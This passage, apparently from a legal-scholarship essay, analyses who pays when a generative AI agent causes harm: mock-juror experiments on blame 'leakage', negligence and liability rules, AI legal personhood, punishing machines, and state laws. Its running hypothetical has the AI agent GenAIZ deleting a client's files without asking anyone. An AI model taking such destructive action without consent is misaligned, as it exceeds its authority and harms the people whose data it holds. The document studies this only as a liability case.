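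Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36.3%) assigned some fault to the AI system at least once. In V's case, 37.1% of verdicts assigned it some fault, compared with 9.5% in the diet case, where the victim's doctor had testified that the AI's plan was safe. Participants also rated how far the AI systems they use can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings correlated only weakly with the fault they assigned to AI (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feelings), and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. Two-thirds of participants rated AI's capacity for both pain and pleasure at zero, so most of those who blamed the system probably did not imagine that it had feelings.

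One participant gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for V's loss because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on Z Inc., which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave GenAIZ 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. The second participant's reasoning makes Z Inc. the obvious party to take on GenAIZ's share in the second phase, while the first participant gave no reason to move it there.

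### Two benchmarks for leakage

We can say that blame has leaked only if we have a view about where it should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues use two such views. In the formulas below, v, d, u and a are the percentages of blame that a juror gives the victim, deployer, user and AI system in the first phase, and v′, d′ and u′ are the percentages that the juror gives the victim, deployer and user in the second.

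On the absolute benchmark, the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, and the victim's and user's shares should stay the same.

Absolute leakage = (v′ − v) + (u′ − u) = a − (d′ − d)

The two expressions are equal because the percentages add up to 100 both times, so the victim and the user must take any part of the AI's share that the deployer does not take.

On the proportional benchmark, all three remaining shares should grow by the same factor, 100/(100 − a), which keeps the ratios between them unchanged.

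Proportional leakage = (v′ − 100v/(100 − a)) + (u′ − 100u/(100 − a)) = 100d/(100 − a) − d′

A negative result means that the deployer took more than its benchmark share.

Three participants who judged the case of the leaked novel, here called Jurors A, B and C, began with identical verdicts: victim 10, deployer 40, user 35, AI system 15.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
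|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute benchmark | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Proportional benchmark | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

When the AI system was removed, Juror A moved all 15 of its points to the deployer. Juror B wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and raised everyone's share almost exactly in proportion. The deployer took only seven of the 15 points, which counts as leakage on the absolute benchmark but not on the proportional one. Juror C cut the deployer's share by ten points, so the victim and the user gained 25 between them. Blame leaked to both on either benchmark.

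Participants had given the AI system some fault in 97 of the verdicts that passed the checks. By the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of them, or 73%: to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional benchmark it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%: to the victim alone in ten, to the user alone in 13 and to both in three. (The second count leaves out two verdicts that had given the AI system all the fault, since there were no other shares to scale up.)

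Jurors also shifted blame toward the deployer. In the 26 verdicts without absolute leakage, the deployer took on all or nearly all of the AI's share. That puts it above its proportional share, as with Juror A, unless it already held all the fault that wasn't the AI's. A deployer can also exceed its proportional share by taking on only part of the AI's share. The deployer took more than its proportional share in at most 69 verdicts, but these figures suggest that jurors shifted blame toward it about as often as away from it, and perhaps more often.

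### Where the AI's share belongs

The gap between 73% and 27% comes from a disagreement about what should happen to the AI's share, which more data would not settle. Anyone who thinks of GenAIZ as Z Inc.'s employee or product will favour the absolute benchmark. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two and held the employer liable for 64%.

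The proportional benchmark treats GenAIZ more like a bankrupt defendant. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court had to decide who should cover the share of a party that couldn't pay. The two solvent defendants were 10% and 40% at fault. The court divided the shortfall in proportion to their fault, refusing to split it equally, so they ended up paying 20% and 80% of the damages.

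I think the bankruptcy comparison is the weaker of the two in V's case. A bankrupt defendant is usually a separate wrongdoer, and the other parties have no special responsibility for what he did. But Z Inc. built GenAIZ and decided what it could do without asking. If a juror assigned GenAIZ 15% of the fault for deleting files without consent, she blamed it for something Z Inc. could easily have prevented, and it would be strange to make V bear part of that share.

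But the absolute benchmark does not suit every juror. A juror who gave GenAIZ a share for acting on a vague request may reasonably think that some of that share belongs to U. Another may conclude that it was a mistake to blame software at all. She then has no leftover fault to reassign, and if her view of the people hasn't changed, she should keep their shares in the same ratio. The 73% therefore measures how often jurors departed from a rule they had not been given. The 27% is better evidence that removing the machine made jurors relatively harsher on the victim or the user.

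Even the lower figure may be too high, because the researchers counted small deviations as leakage. They ignored only deviations of up to one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was greater. For Jurors A, B and C, the limit was 1.5 points. Suppose a fourth juror started from the same verdict and meant to scale everyone up, but rounded to multiples of five and entered 10, 45 and 45. The user's share would be 3.8 points above the benchmark, so her verdict would count as leakage.

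People are much better at ranking parties by fault than at dividing fault precisely. When one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent a harm than another, participants gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When they judged that two parties had the same duty and the same ability, they gave them shares of fault within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons.

The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault among the same parties twice without hearing anything new. Some people change their answers when they repeat a task, which may explain part of the apparent leakage.

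### What the percentages are worth

How much leakage costs a victim depends on two sets of rules. One governs what a victim loses for his own fault.

- Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's percentage from his damages.
- Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing.
- Under modified comparative negligence, the court deducts his percentage until it reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%, at which he recovers nothing.

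The other set of rules governs how much each defendant owes. Under proportionate liability, a defendant pays only for its own percentage of the fault, even if the other defendant has no money. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any defendant at fault. That defendant can usually try to recover the other's share afterwards, but bears the loss if the other cannot pay.

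Suppose a jury reached the same verdicts as Jurors A, B and C in V's case, and V lost $100,000. Under comparative negligence, he is owed $100,000 × (1 − v′/100).

| Verdict (V, Z Inc., U) | Owed to V under comparative negligence | Z Inc. pays under proportionate liability | U pays under proportionate liability | The most Z Inc. may have to pay under joint and several liability | Owed to V under contributory negligence |
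|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| B: 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 | $0 |
| C: 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

Under comparative negligence, each point of blame shifted to V always costs him $1,000. Blame shifted to U costs V nothing if U can pay, but a small restaurant may not have $45,000. If U has nothing, proportionate liability leaves V with only Z Inc.'s payment, which is $55,000 on Juror A's verdict and $30,000 on Juror C's. Joint and several liability would narrow the $25,000 difference between the verdicts to $15,000, because V could also collect U's share from Z Inc. The remaining difference reflects the fault that Juror C assigned to V.

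Juror C's verdict also leaves V no better off than if GenAIZ had stayed on the list. If GenAIZ had kept its 15% and paid nothing, Z Inc. would have owed V $40,000 and U would have owed V $35,000, again a total of $75,000. The difference is that Z Inc. pays $10,000 less.

Where V lives may matter more than any of this. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as still applying contributory negligence. Ten states, including California and New York, generally use comparative negligence without a threshold. Most of the others have a threshold of 50% or 51%. Many states make exceptions for particular kinds of claims.

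Participants in the second phase gave V 41.2% of the fault on average, probably mostly because of the two emails. With that share, he would receive $58,800 in California if both defendants can pay, and nothing in Maryland. Thresholds also mean that a small disagreement about fault can cost a plaintiff the whole award. Of the 51 participants in one group that judged his case, 17 put his share between 50% and 70%, which would leave him with nothing in a state with a 50% threshold. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026).

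### Whether jurors adjust fault to change the payout

The third phase tested whether jurors who know the rules change their percentages to get the result they want. The researchers taught a third of the participants comparative negligence and proportionate liability, neither of which has a threshold. The others learned one rule with a threshold and one without. The threshold rule was contributory negligence, the 50% bar, joint and several liability, or a version of joint and several liability that applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Everyone then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed who would owe what.

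Few participants moved their verdicts across a threshold. Of the 258 who had learned a threshold rule, 10 did, nine of them in the victim's favour. Of the 131 who had not, 3 crossed the threshold that the other group had learned about. No single rule had a statistically significant effect. With all four rules combined, knowing the rule raised the chance of a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

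The jurors who did cross a threshold rarely admitted why. One had given V 50% of the fault. After learning that 50% would leave V with nothing, this juror changed it to 49%, called that "a small adjustment" and repeated the same reasons. Another, judging the leaked novel, raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could have to pay for everyone. None of the explanations mentioned the money. The second juror instead assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which nothing in the case suggested.

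The study does not show that real juries ignore the payout. The participants had already divided the fault twice, and the survey's reminder of their earlier answers probably encouraged them to stay consistent. A real jury that learns the rule does so before reaching any verdict. Many participants also had nothing to adjust. In the contributory negligence cases, only 23% of the second-phase verdicts gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected a sympathetic juror to be tempted to reduce the victim's share to zero.

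Actual verdicts look different. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury verdicts from 2001 and 2005. In states with no fault threshold for recovering damages, juries put more than half the fault on the plaintiff in 21.9% of cases. In states where that finding left the plaintiff with nothing, the figure was about 7.5%. Most of those states tell juries about the rule.

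Nguyen and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational. People who expect a jury to blame them for most of an accident have less reason to sue in a state with a threshold, so their cases may never reach a jury. This probably explains part of the difference, but if it were the only cause, every lower range of fault should have become more common by the same factor. Instead, findings below 40% were almost equally common in both groups of states (50% and 52%), while findings from 40% to 50% rose from about 28% to about 40%. Juries seem to have reduced some plaintiffs' share of fault enough for them to still recover damages.

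Real juries can also adjust the damages. Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998) found in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* that mock jurors who knew about the threshold assigned more fault to defendants but made smaller awards, so the total cost to defendants hardly changed. In V's case the loss was always $100,000, so participants could not adjust it.

Similar doubts apply to the leakage results as evidence about trials. The participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, without witnesses, lawyers or other jurors. More importantly, they were first asked to blame the AI system and then had that option taken away, whereas a real verdict form never includes it. Some jurors in V's trial would blame GenAIZ anyway, but others would never think of giving it a percentage, so they would have none to reassign. The experiment shows that blame can leak when jurors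 have to reassign it, but how often this happens in court is unknown.

### Making one defendant pay for both

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a harm that no one can divide between them. Nevada and Oregon already apply a similar rule to certain kinds of pollution, although both generally limit negligent defendants to their own shares. The EU's new product liability rules also let a victim collect everything from any one of the companies liable for the same damage. According to the law firm White and Williams, California holds defendants in the same chain of distribution jointly responsible in strict liability cases where a defective product caused all the damage. That rule would not help V collect U's share, since U used GenAIZ and did not sell it.

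The experiment offers some support for this proposal's claim that jurors would not invent fault to make a rich company pay. In the two cases that tested ordinary joint and several liability, the company had played no part in the harm. Participants who learned the rule had assigned the company no fault in 58 of 68 verdicts in the second phase, and they changed only two of those 58 to assign it some. Raising the company's share by one point would have made it liable for the user's share as well.

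The proposal does less about leakage itself. It protects a victim when blame leaks to a user who cannot pay, but not when blame leaks to the victim. That happened in 40 of the 97 verdicts, including those in which some blame also leaked to the user. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the cost to small developers and deployers, but the proposal could also hurt users. If Z Inc. were a start-up that had gone bankrupt and U owned his restaurant's building, Juror A's verdict would let V collect the full $90,000 from U, who was 35% at fault. U could end up paying for the missing consent request, much as the human operator takes the blame in Elish's moral crumple zones.

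A judge might deal with the problem more directly by instructing jurors to treat what GenAIZ did as Z Inc.'s own conduct when they divide the fault, as courts do with an employee's conduct. Jurors could then blame Z Inc. for the deletion, rather than only V or U. This would require a change in the law in places that do not already attribute an AI system's acts to its deployer, and jurors might not follow the instruction. Researchers could test whether they do by adding it to the second phase for half the participants and comparing how much fault each half assigns to V.

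## Deciding whether the system itself should be sued or punished

Lawmakers could also deal with GenAIZ's share of the fault by letting V sue GenAIZ. The verdict form would then list GenAIZ separately, and GenAIZ would owe V its percentage of the damages. Some scholars have considered going further and punishing AI systems that do serious harm. Both ideas remain open even if resentment toward GenAIZ is unfitting, since courts already hear claims against ships, which nobody thinks are capable of ill will.

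### What legal personhood is

The orthodox theory, as *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) calls it, defines a legal person as anything with legal rights or duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to pay a debt. On this view, almost anything could be a legal person if the law made it one. The rival bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and duties. American law already treats companies, ships and municipalities as legal persons.

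Giving legal rights to something other than a human being is an old idea. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) mentions a commentary on Church law from 1250 in which Pope Innocent IV described how monasteries could hold certain rights as fictional persons, although they had no souls. Companies are in a similar position, and so are universities. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) points out that a university could not do its work without being able to employ staff, make contracts and own buildings. Its rights rest on the interests of the people it serves, so they don't depend on whether the university is conscious.

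List would apply the same test to AI. He thinks the law should make a system a legal person only if that promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves, chiefly human beings. So whether V should be able to sue GenAIZ depends on whether that would make V and other people better off, and GenAIZ's lack of feeling is no objection. In 2021 List suspected that legal personhood would not promote those interests while systems had limited autonomy, but that this could change. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) concludes that neither the practical nor the moral reasons for making AI systems legal persons are strong enough yet.

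### Insured machines and electronic persons

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for what it does. To be fit, a system must be able to make moral judgements and act on them. Assets, financial guarantees or insurance might have to back the arrangement to cover fines and compensation. Where it is unrealistic to make a system a responsible agent but society still wants to use it, List suggests that strict liability for its owners or operators may be appropriate.

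GenAIZ would fail the fitness test, so Z Inc. would have to accept responsibility for it before offering it to anyone. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding and that regulators can check a system's quality in other ways. It also argues that a transfer agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if independent grounds exist for holding the group responsible. That is a good point about blame, because signing an agreement does not make Z Inc. careless about V's interests. It matters less for compensation, since the shipowner in Duluth had to pay for the damage to the dock even though his crew had acted prudently.

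In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it listed electronic personhood alongside other options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

According to *Tool or Colleague*, hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter in 2018 condemning the idea. They accused the Parliament of overrating what robots could do and rejected the legal models on which a robot's status could be based. Treating a robot like a human being, they argued, would give it human rights. It could not be treated like a company or a trust, because a company has people who represent and direct it, and a trust needs a human trustee. The argument about companies is the weakest, since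 lawmakers could require every robot to have a human representative. The Parliament changed its mind anyway, and in October 2020 it recommended that new liability rules start from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

Critics also suspected that manufacturers wanted AI systems to be made electronic persons to escape responsibility. List replies that directors and managers remain responsible for what they do even though their company is a legal person, and that the same would hold for the people behind an AI system. This is true of their own misconduct, but the critics worry that an AI system's owners would be protected like shareholders, who normally lose no more than they invested, however much the company owes.

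### An entity that owes more than it holds

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the fullest version of this objection in 2017. They accept that a legislature can make a robot a legal person by declaring it one. But they argue that a legal duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and that people would have strong reason to put robots in charge of the activities most likely to produce lawsuits. Once a robot's money ran out, its victims could recover nothing more. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate identity and make its owners pay (piercing the veil), but they do so rarely and might find no precedent for a new kind of entity.

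Their main example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of governments tried to support the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985 and the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the governments, but the English courts held that the council alone was liable for the debts.

Suppose Z Inc. turns GenAIZ into a legal person, gives it a small bank account and has no further liability. As in the negligence example, one in every 10,000 jobs results in a wrongful deletion, and a 20-cent consent request prevents nine in ten of these deletions. V sues and wins his full $100,000. If a loss empties the account, Z Inc. can create a new entity and fund it with the same small sum.

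| GenAIZ's account | V recovers | V's unpaid loss | What a consent request saves Z Inc. per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $98,000 | $0.18 |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $1.80 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $9.00 |

With $2,000 in the account, Z Inc. would spend 20 cents to save 18, so it has no financial reason to add the request, even though doing so would save other people $9 per job. With $20,000, it would add the request, but V would still lose most of his money. An entity can therefore hold enough money to encourage basic care but far too little to compensate the people it harms.

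The usual reply is to require insurance or make the owner guarantee the debt. If GenAIZ had to carry $1 million of cover, V would be paid in full. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a premium that matched the risk would be about $10 per job without the consent request and $1 with it, so Z Inc. would again have good reason to add the request. This works only if the insurer can find out how the agent behaves, because a careful developer would save nothing if every developer paid the same premium. An owner's guarantee has the same effect without an insurer, provided the owner has the money.

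That reply meets the objection about empty accounts, but it also removes most of the reason for making GenAIZ a legal person. Most countries require drivers to carry liability insurance without treating cars as legal persons, and the law could likewise require Z Inc. to insure itself against harm GenAIZ causes. A separate entity does have one advantage, which is that if Z Inc. went bankrupt, its other creditors could not take money that belonged to GenAIZ. But a fund held in trust for victims would protect them just as well.

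### Punishing a machine

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch ask whether criminal law should apply to AI systems directly. They focus on cases where an AI system does something that would be a crime for a person, but no human behind it has committed a crime. A Swiss art project came close to this in 2014. The artists gave a program a weekly bitcoin budget to buy random goods on an illegal online market, and it bought ecstasy pills. Police seized the exhibit but later returned everything except the drugs, and nobody was charged.

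Abbott and Sarch think a coherent case can be made for punishing AI. A conviction could deter developers and owners who stand to lose a valuable system, and it could express condemnation on behalf of the victims. They answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind by pointing out that the law already convicts companies by attributing employees' states of mind to them, and that some offences require no guilty mind. They still decide against punishing AI because it could have serious drawbacks and would require radical changes in the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

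Their conclusion is better supported than their case for the other side. If punishing GenAIZ deters anyone, it does so by costing Z Inc. money, and a fine on Z Inc. would do that directly. The comparison with companies also fails in the very cases that interest them. When a court convicts a company of fraud, some employee usually intended to deceive, but in these cases no human has a guilty mind that could be attributed to the machine.

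Many people seem to want machines punished anyway. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and three colleagues ran two studies with 3,559 participants. They asked how responsible and aware automated agents were, and whether they should be punished, compared with the people and companies that existing law could hold liable. Participants wanted to punish the automated agents even though they attributed practically no mental states to them and did not believe the punishment would deter anyone or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let such agents own assets, without which the agents could not pay fines.

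Averages can produce this apparent contradiction even when no individual holds both views. Some participants may have favoured punishment and expected it to work, while others rejected it as pointless. The later experiments on blame by Lima and colleagues suggest such a split, since some participants blamed AI systems as much as the humans involved and others refused to blame the systems. Those experiments measured blame rather than the wish to punish, so they don't replicate the earlier result. Some participants in the punishment studies may also have understood punishment as little more than switching the machine off.

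### Deleting, retraining and withdrawing a model

Whether switching a machine off is a punishment depends on why someone does it and how it affects the machine. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard definition, punishment is something unpleasant that an authority deliberately imposes on an offender for an offence. Joel Feinberg added that it expresses condemnation. A simple test for GenAIZ is whether Z Inc. would have done the same thing if its testers had found the fault before any customer lost data.

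Retraining GenAIZ to ask before it deletes anything would easily pass that test, so it is repair. Taking GenAIZ off the market while engineers look for the cause is a precaution. Deleting the model could also be a precaution if nobody can make it safe. But if Z Inc. deletes GenAIZ and releases a successor trained in the same way, customers are no safer, and the announcement does little except reassure them. Frightened customers benefit from reassurance only if it is accurate.

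As far as anyone can tell, none of these measures punishes GenAIZ, because there is no good evidence that any is unpleasant for it. Deletion is the least certain case. Altehenger and Menges count frustrating a desire as a possible harm, and if a system had desires, deletion would end its chance of fulfilling them. Someone who believed GenAIZ had desires would need a much better reason to delete it than V's anger.

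V has a practical reason to oppose a quick deletion, because he may need the model to prove his case. An expert can rerun the task only if the model still exists. Z Inc. should save a copy of the version that did the damage, along with its settings and logs, before it repairs or deletes anything.

Deleting a model can still punish a company, or at least take away what it gained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The models were the company's property, so the company bore the loss.

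English law once had a similar rule for objects and animals. If a cart or an animal killed someone, an inquest jury could declare it, or its value, forfeit to the Crown as a "deodand". In the early 1840s, juries began to impose large deodands on locomotives, and the railway companies had to pay them. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, gave families the right to sue for compensation when someone's fault caused a relative's death. The railways still had to pay, but now for their own or their staff's fault, and the money went to the bereaved.

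### States that forbid AI personhood

Most American lawmakers who have taken up the subject want to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, under which AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2024, Utah banned government bodies from granting or recognising such personhood.

Sources disagree on how many states beyond those two prohibit AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes North Dakota, but Liebman explains that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill and kept only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 to 2 in March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), both chambers of Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April that excludes AI from the definitions of "human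 being", "life" and "natural person". That wording would not obviously stop the state from creating a company-like status for AI, since a company isn't a natural person either. Hoel and Aguirre wrote in November that at least four states explicitly prohibit AI personhood.

Several sponsors of bills denying AI personhood want to stop people and companies from using AI to avoid liability. Oklahoma's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*), and presented the bill as a way to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto the AI. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed barring anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The sponsor of Ohio's bill told News From The States that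 courts should find that a human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

These laws do less for someone like V than their sponsors suggest. GenAIZ is not a legal person in any state, with or without a ban, and V must still prove negligence or a defect. California's AB 316 addresses the excuse directly, without deciding what AI is. A ban can also come with rules that hold the wrong human liable. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, and would hold their users liable. In V's case the user is U, who knew least about what GenAIZ might do. A 2026 Missouri House bill at least reflects this difficulty, because it defines an end-user as someone who relies on an AI system without controlling it.

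The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science, and suggests that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. That would be sensible for the parts that declare AI unconscious, but the rule that companies are responsible for their products needs no expiry date because it doesn't depend on the science of consciousness.

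### Delaware's AI companies

Delaware is considering a move in the other direction. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage and a single person or firm would own. Companies could at first form AICs only in a supervised trial. Nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). In October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

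The plan's backers argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Spotlight Delaware reports that companies are instead attracted by the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield, which the draft also provides.

Suppose Z Inc. had formed an AIC that repaired websites and was run by GenAIZ. V could sue the AIC in its own name. The court would presume that the AIC knew anything GenAIZ had stored or could work out, and that GenAIZ intended both its acts and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. GenAIZ would also have to keep a signed record of every action. With these rules, V would avoid some difficult arguments about what a machine knows.

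But Z Inc. would not be liable merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when it deleted the files. This requires, among other things, enough capital for its business and a minimum amount of cash set by the state. There are exceptions for fraud, wilful violations of law and business outside the AIC's stated purpose. V could still sue Z Inc. for its own carelessness in leaving out the consent request, but his argument that Z Inc. should be liable for GenAIZ as an employer is for a technician would fail.

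The draft also includes something like an owner's guarantee. The owner must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and creditors can enforce this. If V won $100,000 from an AIC with $20,000, Z Inc. would seem to have to make up the difference. But under another clause, the AIC's debts are its own, and the owner does not have to contribute merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide which rule prevails, and V should not have to pay for that lawsuit. The guarantee is also worth only what the owner has. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized when they apply, but the owner can itself be a limited liability company that later runs short of money.

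Outsiders would have trouble checking any of this, because under the draft Delaware's public-records law would not cover the records that companies submit to the trial's supervisors. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control every AI system, that owners register their systems, and that courts be able to read how a system reached its decisions. Registration and readable records would help V whether or not GenAIZ became a legal person.

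### When suing the system would help

The effect on V depends on what happens to his other claims. Jurors A, B and C all started from a verdict that assigned 10% of the fault to V, 40% to Z Inc., 35% to U and 15% to GenAIZ. If damages were $100,000 and GenAIZ were a legal person with $20,000, it could pay its $15,000 share, and V would receive $90,000 under proportionate liability. If GenAIZ had only $2,000, V would receive $77,000. The mock juror who gave GenAIZ 65% put no separate blame on Z Inc. Under that verdict, GenAIZ would owe V $65,000 but could pay only $2,000, and Z Inc. would owe nothing.

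Making GenAIZ liable would therefore add to human accountability only if V kept all his current claims against Z Inc. and U, and if Z Inc. or an insurer had to cover whatever GenAIZ could not pay. Z Inc. should also have to hand over the records showing who decided what GenAIZ could do. Making GenAIZ liable would replace human accountability if a judgment against it ended the case, if Z Inc. could lose no more than it had put into the account, or if jurors could reduce Z Inc.'s share by increasing GenAIZ's. Punishment would do the same if Z Inc. could delete the model and then refuse to explain why it had no consent request.

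Suing the system would be most useful when the victim could not find or sue anyone else. Maritime law has long allowed claims against a ship itself, which can be arrested in port and sold to pay the debt even if its owner is on another continent. An AI agent with no traceable owner might hold money that a court could seize in the same way. But whoever releases such an agent anonymously is unlikely to have registered it or bought insurance, so its victims could recover only what the agent held.
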